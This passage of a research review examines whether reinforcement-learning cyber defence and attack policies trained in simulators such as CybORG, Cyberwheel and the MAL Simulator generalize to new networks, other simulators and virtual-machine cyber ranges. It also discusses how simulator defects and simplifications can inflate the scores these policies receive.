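One remedy is to give the policy a graph of connected machines instead of a fixed list. In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Nyberg and Johnson (2024) turned the CAGE 2 observation into such a graph and applied the same small neural network to every node, so the policy works on a network of any size.

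They made seven versions of the network, from the original 16 nodes (which include routers) down to 10, by removing machines that the attackers could do without. They trained graph-based defenders only on the version with 13 nodes and only against Meander. For comparison, they trained a separate defender with the usual fixed list on each version. The table shows how often a defender got through an episode without any penalty, using the graph-based defender that did so most often overall:

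| Nodes in the network | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based, trained on 13 nodes | 10% | 4% | 44% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 89% |
| Fixed list, retrained for each network | 49% | 0% | 77% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Averaged over all seven networks, the best graph-based defender by total score lost 113 points, the retrained defenders lost 78 and untrained ones lost 2,104. The graph-based defender therefore kept most of its skill on networks it had never seen. On 11 nodes, it had perfect episodes in a third of its attempts while the retrained defender had none, so the retrained defenders' scores aren't the best achievable.

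The results vary erratically with network size, and the number of machines can't explain the pattern. The rules for Remove may be responsible. Nyberg and Johnson left out decoys because the observation lacks the information a defender needs to place them. Every Restore loses the defender a point. That leaves Remove as the only way to evict an intruder without a penalty, but it never works on some machines, including Enterprise 0. If a network's only routes for the attacker went through such machines, no defender could achieve a perfect episode on it.

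Later defenders for CAGE 4, including KEEP, build on the same idea. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes a defender that condenses a network of any size into a fixed-size summary and chooses from a fixed set of actions, so it doesn't need retraining when the network changes.

A graph-based policy can't memorize positions, but it could still learn a simulator defect. If an exploit wrongly failed on every machine with a certain service, a policy that can see the service could learn to neglect those machines, and it would do the same on new networks. Good scores on unfamiliar layouts would then not show that the policy is unaffected by simulator errors.

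### Attack policies moved to another simulator

Another simulator has different code and presumably different defects, so if a policy still works there, its success can't be due to the first simulator's errors. Moving a policy between simulators is difficult because they also describe the network differently and offer different actions.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tried this with attackers instead of defenders. They trained policies in Cyberwheel and ran them without retraining in NetSecGame, which is fairly similar to Cyberwheel, and in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, which differs more. They did not use CybORG. A handwritten translator converts each simulator's observations into a common list of how far the attack on each machine has progressed, then converts the policy's choice into an action in that simulator. An optional second stage adds an encoder, a neural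 network trained so that another network can't identify which simulator an observation came from.

| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | not reported |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

Saika and colleagues interpret the translator's fall from 99.1% to 47.4% as a sign of heavy reliance on Cyberwheel's structure, and credit the encoder with cutting that gap by 70%. But the gap shrank because the policy got worse in Cyberwheel, while the win rate in NetSecGame did not rise. The gap is therefore a poor measure of transfer. Some of the fall may also come from difficulty, since they describe the NetSecGame task as harder, but measuring how much would require a policy trained there from the start.

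The result in CyberBattleSim is more impressive, although it covers only 20 episodes, so the true win rate could be as low as 83%. Without the encoder, the policy did almost nothing and captured no machines, while random actions captured some. It failed because the same position in its list of input numbers meant something different in each simulator, so the failure doesn't show whether the policy had learned Cyberwheel's errors.

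Saika and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about real systems. They compared the mix of action types that transferred policies use with that of a reference policy run on virtual machines, using a measure that is zero for identical mixes. The transferred policies scored 0.087 and 0.085, and the original policy scored 0.111. These figures don't show that a transferred attack would succeed, because a policy can use the right mix of actions on the wrong machines. They leave full tests on virtual machines to later work, where they expect obstacles that simulators omit, such as exploits that don't match the installed software version.

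### From a simulator to virtual machines

An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so whether an exploit works depends on how those systems actually behave. CybORG was supposed to include an emulator for replaying its scenarios, but according to Nyberg and Johnson, the public release contains only the simulator, and the developers have confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped. A team that wants to run a CybORG-trained defender on virtual machines has to build the connection itself.

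The closest documented case uses a different simulator. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained graph-based defenders in simulation and then ran them on 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The training, described in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), varied the network's shape and the attacker's strategy and starting point. On the virtual machines, an automated attack tool had two hours per episode, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other subnets. The defender lost points for machines the attacker controlled and for those it took out of service.

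They trained one policy with accurate alerts and another with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts for each type of attack step. On the emulated network, the false-alert rate was about 1.7%, and it rose to 3.3% when simulated users were at work. The table gives the average scores with users present:

| Defender | Attacker explores widely | Attacker takes the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
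| Acts on every alert | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Trained with 1% errors | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Five people with log-analysis experience | −2,875 | −2,956 |

The policy trained with accurate alerts scored worse than a defender that did nothing. The attacker took less from it than from any other automated defender, but it lost more than 11,000 points per episode for machines it disabled itself, often because of false alerts. Every alert in its training simulator was true, so reacting immediately was correct there. The policy trained with a few alert errors lost less than half as many points for its own actions.

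This is the clearest example in these studies of a policy that fits an artifact and fails when the artifact disappears. The cause is again a simplification rather than a bug. Changing that one feature of training removed much of the harm, though luck in training may account for some of the difference, since the comparison appears to involve one policy of each kind. The size of the drop between simulator and virtual machines is also unknown, because *The MAL Simulator* leaves a close comparison to later work.

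Even the better policy scored worse than doing nothing against the attacker that took the shortest route. Based on the average penalties, attack damage would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily for the policy's interventions to be worthwhile. This result has more to do with how the researchers weighted downtime than with the simulator.

Emulation also introduced faults. The attack tool barely worked for a number of rounds. Nyberg and colleagues credited their defenders with stopping it until they found that a defender that did nothing did just as well. An early version of the blocking action also cut off alerts from the blocked machine, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. The simulated users kept switching machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Two faults lasted throughout the evaluation: the attacker's first machine lacked its monitoring software,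 and one type of attack step never produced an alert.

Some of these resemble errors in CybORG. As in CAGE 2, which reported success for every Remove, the defenders assumed that their actions always succeeded, but commands sometimes failed because a queue was full. The scoring also counted a shutdown from the moment the defender sent the command, so a defender whose command failed would have lost points for downtime that never happened, as with a discarded Restore in CAGE 4. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into how the network is imitated and how the defender's task is modeled, and virtual machines improve only the imitation.

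Training directly on virtual machines avoids the simulator but takes far longer. Wolk and colleagues cite an emulated network on which an episode lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so a million episodes in a row would take at least 38 years. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) reduces the number of real episodes by learning a model of the emulated network and training mostly inside that model. This replaces a handwritten simulator with a learned one, which can also have errors.

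### Why a defect can survive these tests

The tests are good at exposing reliance on simplifications, such as an attacker that never returns, a fixed order of machines or alerts that are always true, but much worse at exposing reliance on coding errors. Wrecker and RandomMeander run on the same code as the attackers they replace, so a decoy that wrongly survives a Restore protects the machine against them too. A defender could keep its score against a new attacker because it depends on such an error.

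Changing the network can alter how a simulator bug affects scores while hiding that the bug is the cause. In the competition version of CAGE 2, an exploit wrongly failed on User 3 and User 4. If the error was tied to the software on those machines, it would have moved with that software when Wolk and colleagues swapped the machines' names. A policy that had learned to neglect User 3 would then neglect a vulnerable machine, and the resulting loss would look exactly like one from a misplaced decoy.

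Changing the network can also shift scores too much to reveal an agent's dependence on a defect worth only a few points. When Bates and colleagues retrained the winning method after two bug fixes, its total loss rose by less than 5 points, while swapping two servers lowered the runner-up's score by 115 points. Moving to another simulator or to virtual machines changes even more at once.

Isolating how much a score depends on a simulator bug requires fixing the bug while keeping the attacker, the network and the policy's weights unchanged. With 1,000 episodes per setting, CAGE 2 scores are precise enough that this comparison would reveal even a one-point dependence on a single bug.
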